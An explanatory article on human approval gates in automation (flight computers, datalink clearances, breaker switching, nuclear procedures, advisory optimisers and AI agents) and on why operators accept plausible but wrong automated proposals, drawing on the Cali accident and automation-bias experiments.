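# Human approval gates and operator overreliance on persuasive automated explanations

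## What an approval gate is and what it is meant to do

An approval gate is a step at which an automated system may not act until a person, the operator, accepts its proposal for an action or setting. The operator may be a pilot, a controller, a plant operator or the user of an AI agent. Cockpits and control rooms have had approval gates for decades. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, now have them too. For example, an agent may pause for its user's confirmation before it deletes a file or sends a payment. Most research on gates comes from human factors, the branch of psychology and engineering that studies people at work with machines. Researchers in this field worry mainly that operators accept proposals that are wrong. A newer worry is that operators may do so more readily when a proposal comes with a fluent written argument for it.

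A route change in an airliner is a simple example of an approval gate. As the aircraft descends towards a busy airport, air traffic control often gives the crew a new route. A pilot enters it into the flight management computer, which steers the aircraft along a stored route. The computer works out the revised route and draws it on the map display, but the aircraft keeps to the old route until a pilot enables the new one. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) described this requirement for the airliners of the time. Before enabling the new route, the pilot can compare the drawn line with the controller's instruction and reject the route if someone has mistyped a waypoint.

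The pause at an approval gate can serve three purposes, and designers do not always say which one they intend. The most familiar is catching errors. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, supports keeping people in the system to monitor the automation and step in when it fails, partly because no designer can foresee every situation a complex system will meet.

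A gate may also bring in knowledge or authority that the machine lacks. A flight computer can calculate the most economical point to start descending, but it has no access to the controller's spoken permission to descend or to the captain's knowledge that a passenger has fallen ill. The pilot may therefore be right to reject that point even if the calculation is correct.

The remaining purpose of an approval gate is to settle who is responsible for the result, by tying a particular person to a particular action. A US federal rule, Part 91.3, makes the pilot in command legally responsible for the outcome of a flight however much automation is in use, according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*.

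In practice, an approval gate can assign responsibility without catching errors. A pilot who presses the key without looking has taken responsibility, and may have supplied the authority that the rules require, but has not caught any errors. A log of approvals is therefore good evidence of who was responsible but very weak evidence that anybody checked.

### Consent and exception

An approval gate is part of a wider arrangement that engineers call supervisory control. A machine with its own sensors, motors and computer runs by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person watches, changes its instructions and occasionally takes over. For example, the operator of a mechanical arm on the seabed can give the computer a routine for unscrewing a nut instead of steering each joint, then start it and take back the controls if the arm goes wrong.

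Supervision of this kind can be close or loose. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a ten-step scale for it that became the standard reference. The wording has since changed, and in the version that the National Research Council reprinted, the steps are roughly as follows.

| Step | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
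| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Decides and acts |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts on its recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a limited time | Vetoes it or lets it pass |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of it afterwards |
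| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if its own rules call for it | May never learn of it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

Step five is an approval gate, so the system waits if the operator is looking elsewhere and doesn't respond. A step-six system would act in that case, even though it can show the same proposal on the same screen and the same person can stop it. Neither default is safe in every situation. For example, an aircraft that waits for permission to descend can fly past the point where it should have started down.

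In aviation, the two arrangements are called management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, as Billings defined it, the automation operates on its own toward its goals but needs the pilot's consent before it starts a new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. His example was the Airbus A320, which will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot takes an enabling action. It was the first case he knew of in an aircraft. Under management by exception, the automation performs every action that the flight requires unless the pilot objects. One aircraft can combine the two. Its flight management computer will fly the stored route to the end if nobody intervenes, which is management by exception, but it changes that route only with the pilot's consent. Management by exception is broader than step six of the scale because it does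 not require that the operator get a warning or a fixed time in which to object.

An off switch lets a pilot stop a device, but it doesn't present a particular action for the pilot to approve or reject. Calling this "consent" stretches the word too far to be useful, although Billings remarked that, if one pushes the principle far enough, even an old yaw damper (a device that steadies the aircraft's nose) works by consent because the pilots can switch it off.

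He liked management by consent because it keeps pilots aware of what the automation is about to do, and he expected it to matter more once "smart" decision-making systems reached the cockpit. But he said the consent has to be informed, and he thought human factors research had yet to work out how to keep it from "becoming perfunctory". He also warned that pilots resent tasks whose only purpose is to show that they are still in their seats, and find ways round them. Pilots may do the same with a confirmation they see as pointless.

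### Where in the work the gate stands

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a single scale from manual to automatic doesn't show which stages are automated. For example, a ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots that the aircraft is getting too close to terrain, gathers and analyses information, but the pilot still chooses and flies the manoeuvre.

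At an approval gate, an operator reviews an action that a machine has chosen before it is carried out. The machine has usually also gathered and analysed much of the information behind the proposal, which limits the errors the operator can catch. Suppose a computer proposes a route based on a wrong wind forecast. If the fuel estimate beside it uses the same forecast, the two will agree, and a pilot who compares them will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the pilot needs a source the computer has not already processed, such as a wind report from another crew on the same route.

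### Names for the ways a gate fails

Overreliance is accepting automated output when it is wrong. A plant operator who accepts a recommended valve setting that overfills a tank has overrelied, whatever their reason for accepting it. Parasuraman and Riley class overreliance as "misuse" of automation and distinguish it from "disuse", the neglect of automation that would have helped. Refusing every proposal would prevent overreliance but make the system useless.

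In its narrow sense, automation bias means using an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself, as when a pilot reads the computer's prediction of fuel on arrival and does not look at the fuel gauges. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the term more loosely, for any tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The narrow sense is worth keeping because it describes how the operator decided, whereas overreliance describes how the decision turned out. An operator who checks a proposal carefully but accepts it because the display hides a fault shows overreliance without automation bias, and telling the operator to be more careful will not prevent this.

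The psychologist Linda Skitka, who studied the bias with colleagues at NASA, divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In *Automation*, she describes an omission error as missing a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. The take-off accident of a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit, which Billings discusses, fits this description. The crew apparently did not check the aircraft's configuration as their procedures required, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them did not work. A commission error is following an automated directive without verifying it, or despite other available information that contradicts it. For example, a crew makes a commission error if it shuts down an engine because of a warning while the engine's own instruments read normal.

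Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant, usually while busy with other tasks. For example, a plant operator who is starting up one unit may stop checking another unit's automatic level controller against its independent gauge. This habit is complacency even if the system has made no wrong proposal, and it causes harm later if the controller fails.

Skitka describes two kinds of error, omission and commission, and an approval gate defends mainly against commission because it puts the machine's proposals before a person. When the machine misses a problem and proposes nothing, the gate gives the operator no occasion to look. An omission can also occur within a proposal. If an agent asks permission to tidy a folder but doesn't mention that the folder holds the only copy of a contract, the user may approve the request without considering the risk.

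### Bainbridge's irony

All this assumes that the operator can judge the proposal. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the best-known reason to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on process plants with some examples from the flight deck. She began with a designer who thinks the operator unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Meanwhile, automation has removed the daily work through which people become good at this.

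The loss occurs in three ways. First, manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who takes over after years of watching may make the process swing around its target, and then be unable to tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. Second, knowledge of the plant fades, because people easily recall only what they use often, and they build that knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Third, operators lose their running picture of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up that picture, but an operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time.

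Automation can also hide a developing fault. A controller that keeps correcting for the fault holds the readings near normal until it can correct no further, so operators see the trend only when it is too late. Requiring operators to record the readings does not guarantee that they take them in. Bainbridge observed that operators can write numbers in a log "without noticing what they are". They could press "accept" with as little attention.

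Bainbridge argued that monitoring a computer's decisions is an impossible task for a human operator. The computer has the job because it decides faster than the operator, considers more dimensions and uses more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what basis the operator should accept or reject those decisions.

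That argument is too strong for some gates, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. A pilot who could never compute the most economical route can still see that the proposed one runs through a thunderstorm. The argument applies when the operator can test the proposal only against the computer's own reasoning. For such cases, Bainbridge concluded that the computer would have to use methods and work at a speed that a person can follow, even if this made it somewhat less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees cannot trace back through the decision to find the point of disagreement.

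She was writing about people who watch a process and take over from it. An approval gate has one advantage over that arrangement, because its prompt signals when the operator should look, but it does not restore the operator's practice or knowledge.

### What the operator has to do

To catch a wrong proposal other than by luck, the operator must notice it, understand it, doubt it, check it, and be able to refuse it in time. Failure at any step lets the error through. The gate's catch rate, meaning the share of wrong proposals it stops, is therefore the product of the chances of success at each step, given success at the earlier ones. If each chance is nine in ten, the gate catches 0.9⁵ of the errors, or about 59 per cent.

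For the route change, noticing means seeing that the line on the map has changed and that the computer is waiting for an answer. Understanding means knowing where the aircraft will go if the pilot accepts. Both depend largely on the display. Doubt depends more on the pilot's history with the system. A pilot who has accepted a thousand sound routes has little reason to suspect the next one, and without some suspicion will not check it. To check the route, the pilot needs evidence from outside the proposal, the skill to read it, and enough spare attention to do so while flying.

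Whether an operator can refuse a proposal in time depends partly on how quickly a failure would unfold. Bainbridge held that failures which unfold within a few seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Even with more time, an operator who refuses needs a workable alternative. Billings found that crews of his day often avoided the cumbersome reprogramming of the flight computer by switching to a simpler level of automation, which could also remove some of the full system's protection. A pilot who rejects a route late in a descent may have to choose between reprogramming the computer with little attention to spare and flying with fewer safeguards, and either prospect can make a doubtful proposal seem good enough to accept.

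## How confirmation steps work in cockpits and control rooms

Depending on the equipment, the key press that lets a machine go ahead may confirm only that the operator picked the right symbol on a screen, or it may stand for a judgement about fuel, weather and terrain.

### Entering a route in the flight computer

To change the route of a Boeing airliner, a pilot types the identifier of a waypoint or radio beacon on a keypad, then presses a key beside the list of waypoints to move it into the route. The computer looks up the identifier in its database and marks the page on the screen as a modification. Investigators went through these steps in a Boeing 757 simulator for the *AA965 Cali Accident Report* (1996) by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil. The map showed the change as a dashed white line until they pressed "execute". The line then turned solid magenta and the aircraft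 turned to follow it. Before pressing "execute", a pilot can erase the change.

The dashed line is a proposal even though the pilot typed the instruction, because it shows the computer's interpretation of that instruction, which may differ from what the pilot meant.

Airlines add a second person to this gate. American Airlines, for example, required its crews to verify the coordinates of a new point and get the other pilot's spoken approval before executing a course change. But Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, cited research in which the second pilot caught relatively few errors, because both pilots had much the same understanding of the aircraft and its surroundings.

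Many training courses teach the sequence "confirm, activate, monitor, intervene", according to *Cockpit Automation*, a page on the aviation safety website SKYbrary. The pilot therefore keeps checking after the key press, watching what the aircraft does and stepping in if it is wrong. SKYbrary also warns that people entering data can feel falsely reassured that the figures must be right because the machine has accepted them.

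Some data enter the flight computer without the crew pressing the "execute" key. Airline dispatchers can send information straight to the computer, and according to the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*, some of it waits in memory until the crew accepts, loads or discards it. Three kinds of message load automatically as soon as a pilot requests them, so the pilot consents to loading the data before seeing them.

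### Accepting a controller's clearance by datalink

Air traffic controllers now send many clearances (permissions to follow a route or change altitude) as text, through a system pilots call datalink. With datalink, a person on the ground makes the proposal, and it passes through two computers before the crew approves it.

A tone and a light or message alert the crew that a clearance has arrived. Both pilots should read it silently before either speaks. Cardosi and Lennertz (2017) explained in *Flight Deck Human Factors Issues for National Airspace System (NAS) En Route* that when a controller speaks on the radio, both pilots hear the words at the same time and each interprets them. If one pilot reads a text message aloud, the other tends to "read" what they have just heard and miss any difference on the screen. ICAO (2020), the UN's aviation agency, gives the same advice for the same reason.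 Cardosi and Lennertz acknowledged that busy crews may not manage this with every message, but said both pilots should always do it for clearances that require manoeuvring the aircraft.

If the message contains a route, the crew presses "load", which copies the route into the flight computer. The computer then checks only whether the clearance has the right format and fits the navigation database, according to the Data Communications Implementation Team's *NAS Data Communications Guide* (2025), the guidance for US crews. The pilots decide whether the route makes sense. Under NAV CANADA's *GOLD reroute procedures* (2026), they verify that the route is complete, that it has no gaps they cannot resolve, that the waypoints are in the right order, and that weather, fuel and similar factors allow it. The crew then executes the route and answers "wilco" (will comply), or answers "unable" and calls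 the controller.

Crews can also answer "standby", but this does not stop the timer that starts when the controller's message goes out, according to L3Harris' *Pilot Handbook U.S. Domestic Controller/Pilot Datalink Communication (CPDLC) Operations* (2026). If the timer runs out, the system alerts the controller. Messages that load a route get a longer timer to allow time for cross-checking. *En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tells controllers not to use datalink for clearances that need immediate action unless voice is unworkable.

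A full change of route can keep pilots' heads down for a long while. The Data Communications Implementation Team advises crews who receive one while taxiing to consider telling the controller and pulling out of the line of traffic to give themselves time.

The datalink gate has a weakness that the flight computer alone does not, because the crew gives consent twice, once to the controller and once to the aircraft, and can do one without the other. NAV CANADA reports incidents in which pilots answered "wilco" and then forgot to execute the route, or learned only afterwards that they could not fly it. Several airlines therefore tell crews to load, review and execute the route before they answer.

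In December 2024, controllers at Gander, in Newfoundland, began using datalink to send new routes to flights about to cross the North Atlantic. The FAA's January 2026 notice, *Failure to Promptly/Correctly Load Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) Route Uplinks*, describes a significant increase in routes that crews loaded late or wrongly. About five minutes after a crew replies "wilco" (will comply), Gander's controllers ask it to report the assigned route. According to OPSGROUP's *NAT CPDLC route uplinks crew confusion and errors*, this tests whether the crew received the right clearance and loaded it, and whether the flight computer matches what the controller sent. Crews were answering before they had loaded the full route, which set off alerts on the ground.

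Some crews had also misunderstood what they accepted. One message reads "cleared to", then the name of a point, then "via route clearance". Pilots took it as permission to fly straight to the point, but it was a new route there. Another message, "cleared route clearance", also gave a new route, but some pilots thought it confirmed the one they had filed. Gander went back to voice in May 2025, and in October announced that it meant to resume datalink routes, possibly before summer 2026. NAV CANADA's procedures describe frequent misunderstanding of the "cleared to" message and recommend a new display format, but older aircraft will keep showing the old one.

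A pilot can read a datalink message carefully and still miss a misplaced waypoint. The message can carry both the waypoint's name and its coordinates, and NAV CANADA warns that some flight computers use the coordinates. If the ground system sends the wrong coordinates, the computer creates a new point with the familiar name in the wrong place and flies to it. The names on the two screens will match, so the error shows only on the map, or in a distance or heading that looks wrong.

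### Switching a circuit breaker

Electricity companies use a confirmation sequence called select-before-operate when they open or close a circuit breaker from a distant control room. Opening the wrong breaker can black out a district, and closing one onto a line where people are working can kill them. WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model*, a manual page for control-room software, explains that changing the position of such a switch requires a defined series of steps and cannot be done just by writing a new value to it.

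First the control computer sends a "select" message that names the device and, in most versions, the operation. The device checks that it can carry this out, arms itself, starts a timer and sends back an echo. If the echo matches what the computer sent, the computer sends "operate". The device acts only if this second message agrees with the first and arrives before the timer runs out. Otherwise the selection lapses and the breaker stays as it was.

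Engineers can adjust the sequence. An ABB motor-protection relay has a configurable timeout, and its owner can choose select-before-operate or direct control, in which a single message moves the breaker. Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security* describes a more secure version that also locks the device, so that once one control station has selected it, it refuses commands from all others. A US smart-grid project document, *AsBuilt Equipment InstallationCommissioning*, assumes that an operator will select and close one breaker before selecting the next.

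This gate requires very little judgement from the operator. The operator chose the breaker, and the echo confirms that the right device received the right command, but not who is working on the line or whether the neighbouring circuits can take the load. Some control software sends "select", checks the echo and sends "operate" after a single click, so the sequence protects against a garbled message without giving the operator a second chance to check the command. Control-room screens often add a separate dialogue box. *Supervisory Control*, an engineering article, describes the purpose of such checks as preventing unintentional activation.

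### Procedures and set points

Operators in a nuclear control room work through written procedures, especially in an emergency. At a given step, the operator may have to check whether the pressure in a vessel is below a certain value, then go to a different page depending on the answer. With a paper procedure, the operator has to find the gauge, read it and decide whether the condition is met.

Computer-based procedures take over part of this work. The engineering standard IEEE 1786 sorts them into three types. The simplest displays the text on a screen. The next adds live readings and works out whether each step's condition holds, so the operator confirms an answer already on the screen. The most advanced can also send commands to the plant, and may carry out a series of steps after one authorisation, until it reaches a point where the designers have set it to stop and wait.

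When a computer-based procedure reads a gauge and suggests the answer, the operator saves time but loses a chance to notice a strange reading on the next gauge. The suggested answer also depends on the sensor behind it. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a control room lamp showed that a relief valve had been sent the signal to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators took the lamp as evidence that it was shut. A computer-based procedure using the same signal would have marked the step complete, and an operator who checked it against the lamp would have agreed.

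Refineries and chemical plants use a similar arrangement in calmer conditions. Automatic controllers hold temperatures and flows at target values called set points. An optimiser, a program with a mathematical model of the plant, calculates which set points would save energy or raise output. In advisory mode, the operator accepts or ignores the recommended values, while in closed-loop mode the optimiser sends them directly to the controllers.

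In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators reviewed the settings and put them into effect. The system cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. In 2018 the companies announced that a successor was controlling the cooling directly. Operators had prompted the change because they found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, although they had learned useful practices from them, such as spreading the load over more machines.

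Google's 2018 system read thousands of sensors and chose new settings every five minutes, so an approval gate would have required 288 answers a day, each about a small adjustment that the next one could undo. Google therefore let operators set limits in advance and take back control at any time, rather than approve each change. The local control system checked every instruction against those limits, and the AI discarded low-confidence actions. Energy savings under the AI's direct control rose from 12 per cent at the start to about 30 per cent some months later.

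Google's announcements did not give the share of recommendations that operators had refused, or how many of those refusals were justified, so it is hard to tell whether removing the gate reduced safety. The gate may have been stopping almost no bad recommendations. But the case does show that the gates likely to be removed first are those that require frequent approval of small, reversible steps, where an automatic limit can rule out the worst outcomes.

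### How the gates differ

| Gate | If the operator does nothing | Time allowed | What one approval covers | Undoing it | Evidence from outside the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight computer entry | The aircraft keeps its old route | No fixed limit, but the aircraft keeps moving | One waypoint or a whole route | Quick in the computer, slower in the air | Charts, radio beacons |
| Datalink clearance | The aircraft keeps its old clearance and a timer alerts the controller | Until the timer runs out, longer for routes | One altitude or a whole route | Needs a new clearance | Charts, weather radar, a call to the controller |
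| Select-before-operate | The selection lapses | Usually seconds | One device | The switch moves back, but people may have lost power or been hurt | Network display, crews in the field |
| Computer-based procedure | The procedure waits while the plant carries on | Depends on the plant | One step, or a series of steps | Varies with the step | Instruments with separate sensors |
| Advisory optimiser | The plant keeps its old set points | Usually until the next recommendation | A group of set points | Usually easy | The operator's knowledge of the plant |

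If the operator does not respond, all five gates block the action. Under management by exception, the action would go ahead unless the operator intervened, as in the veto windows of some weapons systems. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied another example, a proposed form of air traffic control in which aircraft would choose more of their own paths and the controller would manage exceptions.

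Failing to respond at these gates can still be dangerous. A datalink clearance may have been issued because another aircraft is in the way, and conditions in a reactor keep changing while an operator finishes a page. Datalink handles a missing response better than the other gates because an unanswered message goes back to a person who can use the radio.

How much a single confirmation covers also matters. An operator can fairly easily judge whether to open one breaker, but a route clearance may contain a dozen waypoints with altitudes and speeds, and the crew answers all of it with one word. A crew that objects to one waypoint has to refuse the whole clearance and negotiate by voice.

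The information available for checking a recommendation, shown in the last column of the table, probably has the most influence on what a gate can catch. A pilot can consult charts and weather radar, whereas an operator at an optimiser's screen may have only the readings that went into the recommendation.

### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists divide human errors into two broad kinds. In a slip, the person intends the right action but does something else, such as clicking on breaker 12 instead of breaker 21. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the intention was wrong, as when they open breaker 21 as planned and this overloads another line. The psychologist James Reason built much of his book *Human Error* (1990) on this distinction. He grouped lapses, such as forgetting to execute a route after answering "wilco", with slips because the plan is sound in both.

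A confirmation step catches slips well if it shows operators what they have selected. An operator who meant to select a different breaker sees "breaker 12" on the prompt and notices the error. The step catches few mistakes in judgement, because the operator still holds the same beliefs when answering the prompt a moment later. In a well-known example from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, a user tells a computer to delete a file, answers "yes" each time it asks for confirmation, and then realises that it was the wrong file. The user had confirmed the wish to delete without reconsidering which file to delete.

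Olson made a similar point about flight computers, writing that people generally detect a wrong entry more easily than a wrong plan. Even a wrong entry can go unnoticed, though, if its effect comes much later. For example, before taxiing, a pilot may type in a waypoint that does not affect the flight for hours.

When the machine proposes the action, the operator types nothing, so entry slips largely disappear. The remaining errors are the machine's wrong decisions, such as a route through a storm or a set point based on a faulty sensor. An "are you sure?" prompt that repeats the proposal was a reasonable way to catch operators' slips, but it is close to useless for catching a machine's wrong decisions unless something on the screen or outside it gives the operator a reason to disagree.

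### When pilots consent to something they have not understood

Wesley Olson, a US Air Force officer, and Nadine Sarter, a human factors researcher, tested how well pilots do at such a gate. In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), they first divided conflicts between a clearance and the pilot's intentions into goal conflicts and implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. For example, it may tell the crew to descend to an altitude above their current one. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine but the automation carries it out badly, by doing less than the pilot expects, or more, or something different.

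In the main experiment of *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while answering a series of clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict. The pilots often failed to detect it, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, which they were most likely to miss when the automation did more than they expected.

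A runway change can trigger more automation than the pilot expects. Olson explained elsewhere that some flight computers delete the altitude restrictions stored for the descent when the pilot selects a different runway. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, which makes the old restrictions useless. But if the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the restrictions still apply, and the crew may break one. The pilot thinks to check only the requested runway change, which is correct, and so misses the deletion.

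Olson and Sarter attributed the results to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty in predicting its behavior. These problems compound each other because pilots in automated cockpits look mainly where they expect something to change. If the automation fails to make an expected change, they are likely to be looking where it should have appeared, but if it makes an extra change, they have no reason to look there. When a gate shows only the result of a change, the pilot has to work out from memory what changed.

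In a simulator study that Olson completed in 1999 for his doctorate, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed to detect one error still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Pilots who used a system that loaded datalink clearances automatically knew less about the current state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft climbed, they were slow to step in, and some began diagnosing a fault in the autopilot.

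That result complicates the case for automatic loading. ALPA's *FAA En Route Domestic CPDLC*, guidance from a pilots' union, reasonably credits it with eliminating typing errors. But a pilot has to read an altitude to type it, so automatic loading may also remove a chance to notice a wrong clearance.

Thirty pilots is a small group, and eight conflicts in eight descents is far more than pilots encounter in ordinary flying. If anything, the frequent conflicts probably led the pilots to perform better than they normally would, since pilots who keep encountering errors have reason to look for more.

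In a survey by Olson and Sarter, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred management by consent to either management by exception or full automation, and most often gave control as the reason. The preference weakened when time was short, when they were busy and when the task was not critical. In those conditions, they leaned towards management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the pilot objects.

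Pilots in the survey wanted consent because it gives them control, but in the experiment they often consented to things they would have refused had they understood them. Time pressure hurt detection most, and it is also a condition in which pilots would rather not be asked. They may be right that a hurried approval is worth little. Letting the automation decide does not solve the problem either, since 78 per cent of the pilots said that automation had surprised them at some time. Refusing is also hard work. Olson noted that more than three-quarters of the difficulties pilots reported with overriding automation were about reprogramming it rather than taking manual control.

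### Cali, 1995

On the night of 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. Aeronautica Civil's investigation found nothing wrong with the aircraft. One of the pilots had executed an entry in the flight computer without verifying it.

The flight had left Miami nearly two hours late, and the captain wanted to make up time. The crew had planned to land on runway 01, and the flight computer was set for that approach. The controller offered runway 19, which they could approach directly from the north. The pilots agreed in a four-second exchange. "We'll have to scramble to get down," the first officer said. They now had to find and read a different chart, reprogram the computer and descend faster. They were flying in the dark through a valley between mountains, without radar coverage.

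Earlier, the controller had cleared the flight to Cali, and the captain had told the computer to fly there directly. The computer then dropped every point in between, which the captain had not expected. One of those points was Tulua, the radio beacon where the approach to runway 19 begins. There is no evidence that either pilot noticed the change until they had flown past Tulua, and they spent much of their remaining time looking for it.

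Meanwhile, the crew had asked to fly directly to Rozo, a beacon near the runway. The approach chart labelled Rozo as R, and one of the pilots entered that letter. But the computer's database assigned R to Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá about 130 miles to the east-north-east. The computer listed twelve beacons, nearest first, with Romeo at the top and Rozo missing. Pilots could call up Rozo only by typing its full name. The two beacons shared a radio frequency and a Morse code identifier, so checking these against the chart would not have revealed the error.

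The pilot entered R intentionally, which made this a mistake rather than a slip, and would have answered "yes" to a prompt reading "direct to R?". But this gate provided better evidence than such a prompt. In the investigators' simulator, the dashed white line for R ran off the edge of the map towards the east-north-east, while Cali lay to the south. Anyone who looked at the line and thought about it would have seen that something was wrong.

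The airline's rule required that check, along with the other pilot's approval. The investigators concluded that the pilot who executed the entry had skipped both, mainly because the crew had put themselves under time pressure. This happened even though American had used a similar accident near Kathmandu in a recent course for well over 95 per cent of its pilots, which the investigators thought this crew had probably attended.

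The unverified entry was one of several errors. In the official findings, which the FAA has republished, investigators also blamed the crew for planning the approach badly, failing to abandon it, losing track of the terrain and not going back to basic radio navigation when the computer confused them. They listed the dropped waypoints and the conflicting names as contributing factors. The crew had one good chance to stop the sequence at the gate, but a slower arrival or a halt to the descent might also have saved them.

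The accident also shows that being able to reverse an entry may offer little protection. A pilot could have replaced R with Rozo in seconds, but the aircraft flew east for about a minute, descending, before the crew recognised the deviation and turned back towards the runway. By then, there were mountains between the aircraft and the runway. The ground proximity warning sounded 13 seconds before the recording ended.

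## Why operators accept plausible but wrong automated output

The pilots at Cali typed the wrong entry themselves. To study how people respond when the machine makes the error, experimenters usually give them a mostly reliable automated aid and deliberately make it fail. In most of these experiments, the evidence that the aid was wrong was on the screen or available with a click. People often did not use that evidence, and researchers still disagree about why.

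### Watching a machine while busy

The standard laboratory demonstration is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. On a simple flight simulator, volunteers simultaneously kept a moving target centred with a joystick, managed fuel by switching pumps, and supervised an automatic system that monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. They were supposed to notice and correct any malfunction the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

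The volunteers caught 33 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and 82 per cent when it varied. In a second experiment, volunteers who had only the gauges to supervise caught about 97 per cent.

The last figure shows that the failures were easy to see for anyone who was looking. Being busy does not explain all the misses either, because the volunteers who caught 82 per cent had the same three tasks. People with other tasks seem to stop checking a machine that behaves the same way from one minute to the next.

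These volunteers worked under management by exception and were not prompted to approve anything. An operator at an approval gate is prompted, but the evidence needed to judge a proposal is often on other instruments, and an operator who has stopped reading those won't have that evidence when the prompt appears.

### An aid that was right 94 per cent of the time

Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested an aid that told people what to do, which is closer to an approval gate. In the first study in Skitka's NASA report, 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They tracked a target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on the map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

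The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on six others. The experimenters warned the students that this could happen and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The students could therefore check any directive against the gauges or the map, which were on the same screen.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
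| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong directives. Yet the aid improved performance overall, because students gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost about six on the twelve it got wrong. They would have been better off without the aid only if a mistake on one of those twelve did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the other 88.

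On average, the students trusted the automated aid too little, so overtrust is unlikely to explain their errors. They estimated that it announced about 81 per cent of events and that about 82 per cent of its directives were right, when the true figure was 94 per cent for both. They still followed about two in three of the wrong directives, even though believing that nearly one directive in five was wrong gave them good reason to check the gauge.

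Attitudes to the aid may still explain why some students did worse than others. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate, or felt that it let them off-load responsibility for the tasks, followed more wrong directives (commission errors). The correlation between off-loading and commission errors was 0.66, which is strong for a study of this kind. But the students reported these attitudes after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done. Skitka's table and text conflict on perceived reliability. According to the table, students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, but according to the text, those who thought it most reliable made the fewest.

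### The engine fire that was not there

Professional pilots have made the same kind of error as students flying for course credit, who have little to lose. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported a simulation with pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The engine-warning system falsely indicated a fire. Before the flights, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators they could check.

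Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. A survey or written exam would have given the experimenters a far too favourable picture of these pilots, who knew the right rule but had not followed it.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, writes that some of the pilots justified the shutdown by "remembering" several indicators of a fire that had not existed. She calls this phantom memory and thinks experience makes it more likely. A pilot who has learned the whole pattern of an engine fire can fill in the parts that are missing.

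The study does not establish when the false memory formed. The pilots may have believed at the time that they had seen the other signs, and so thought they had checked properly. Or they may have shut the engine down on the message alone and formed the memory later. Either way, an operator's honest account of why they approved a proposal is poor evidence that they checked it.

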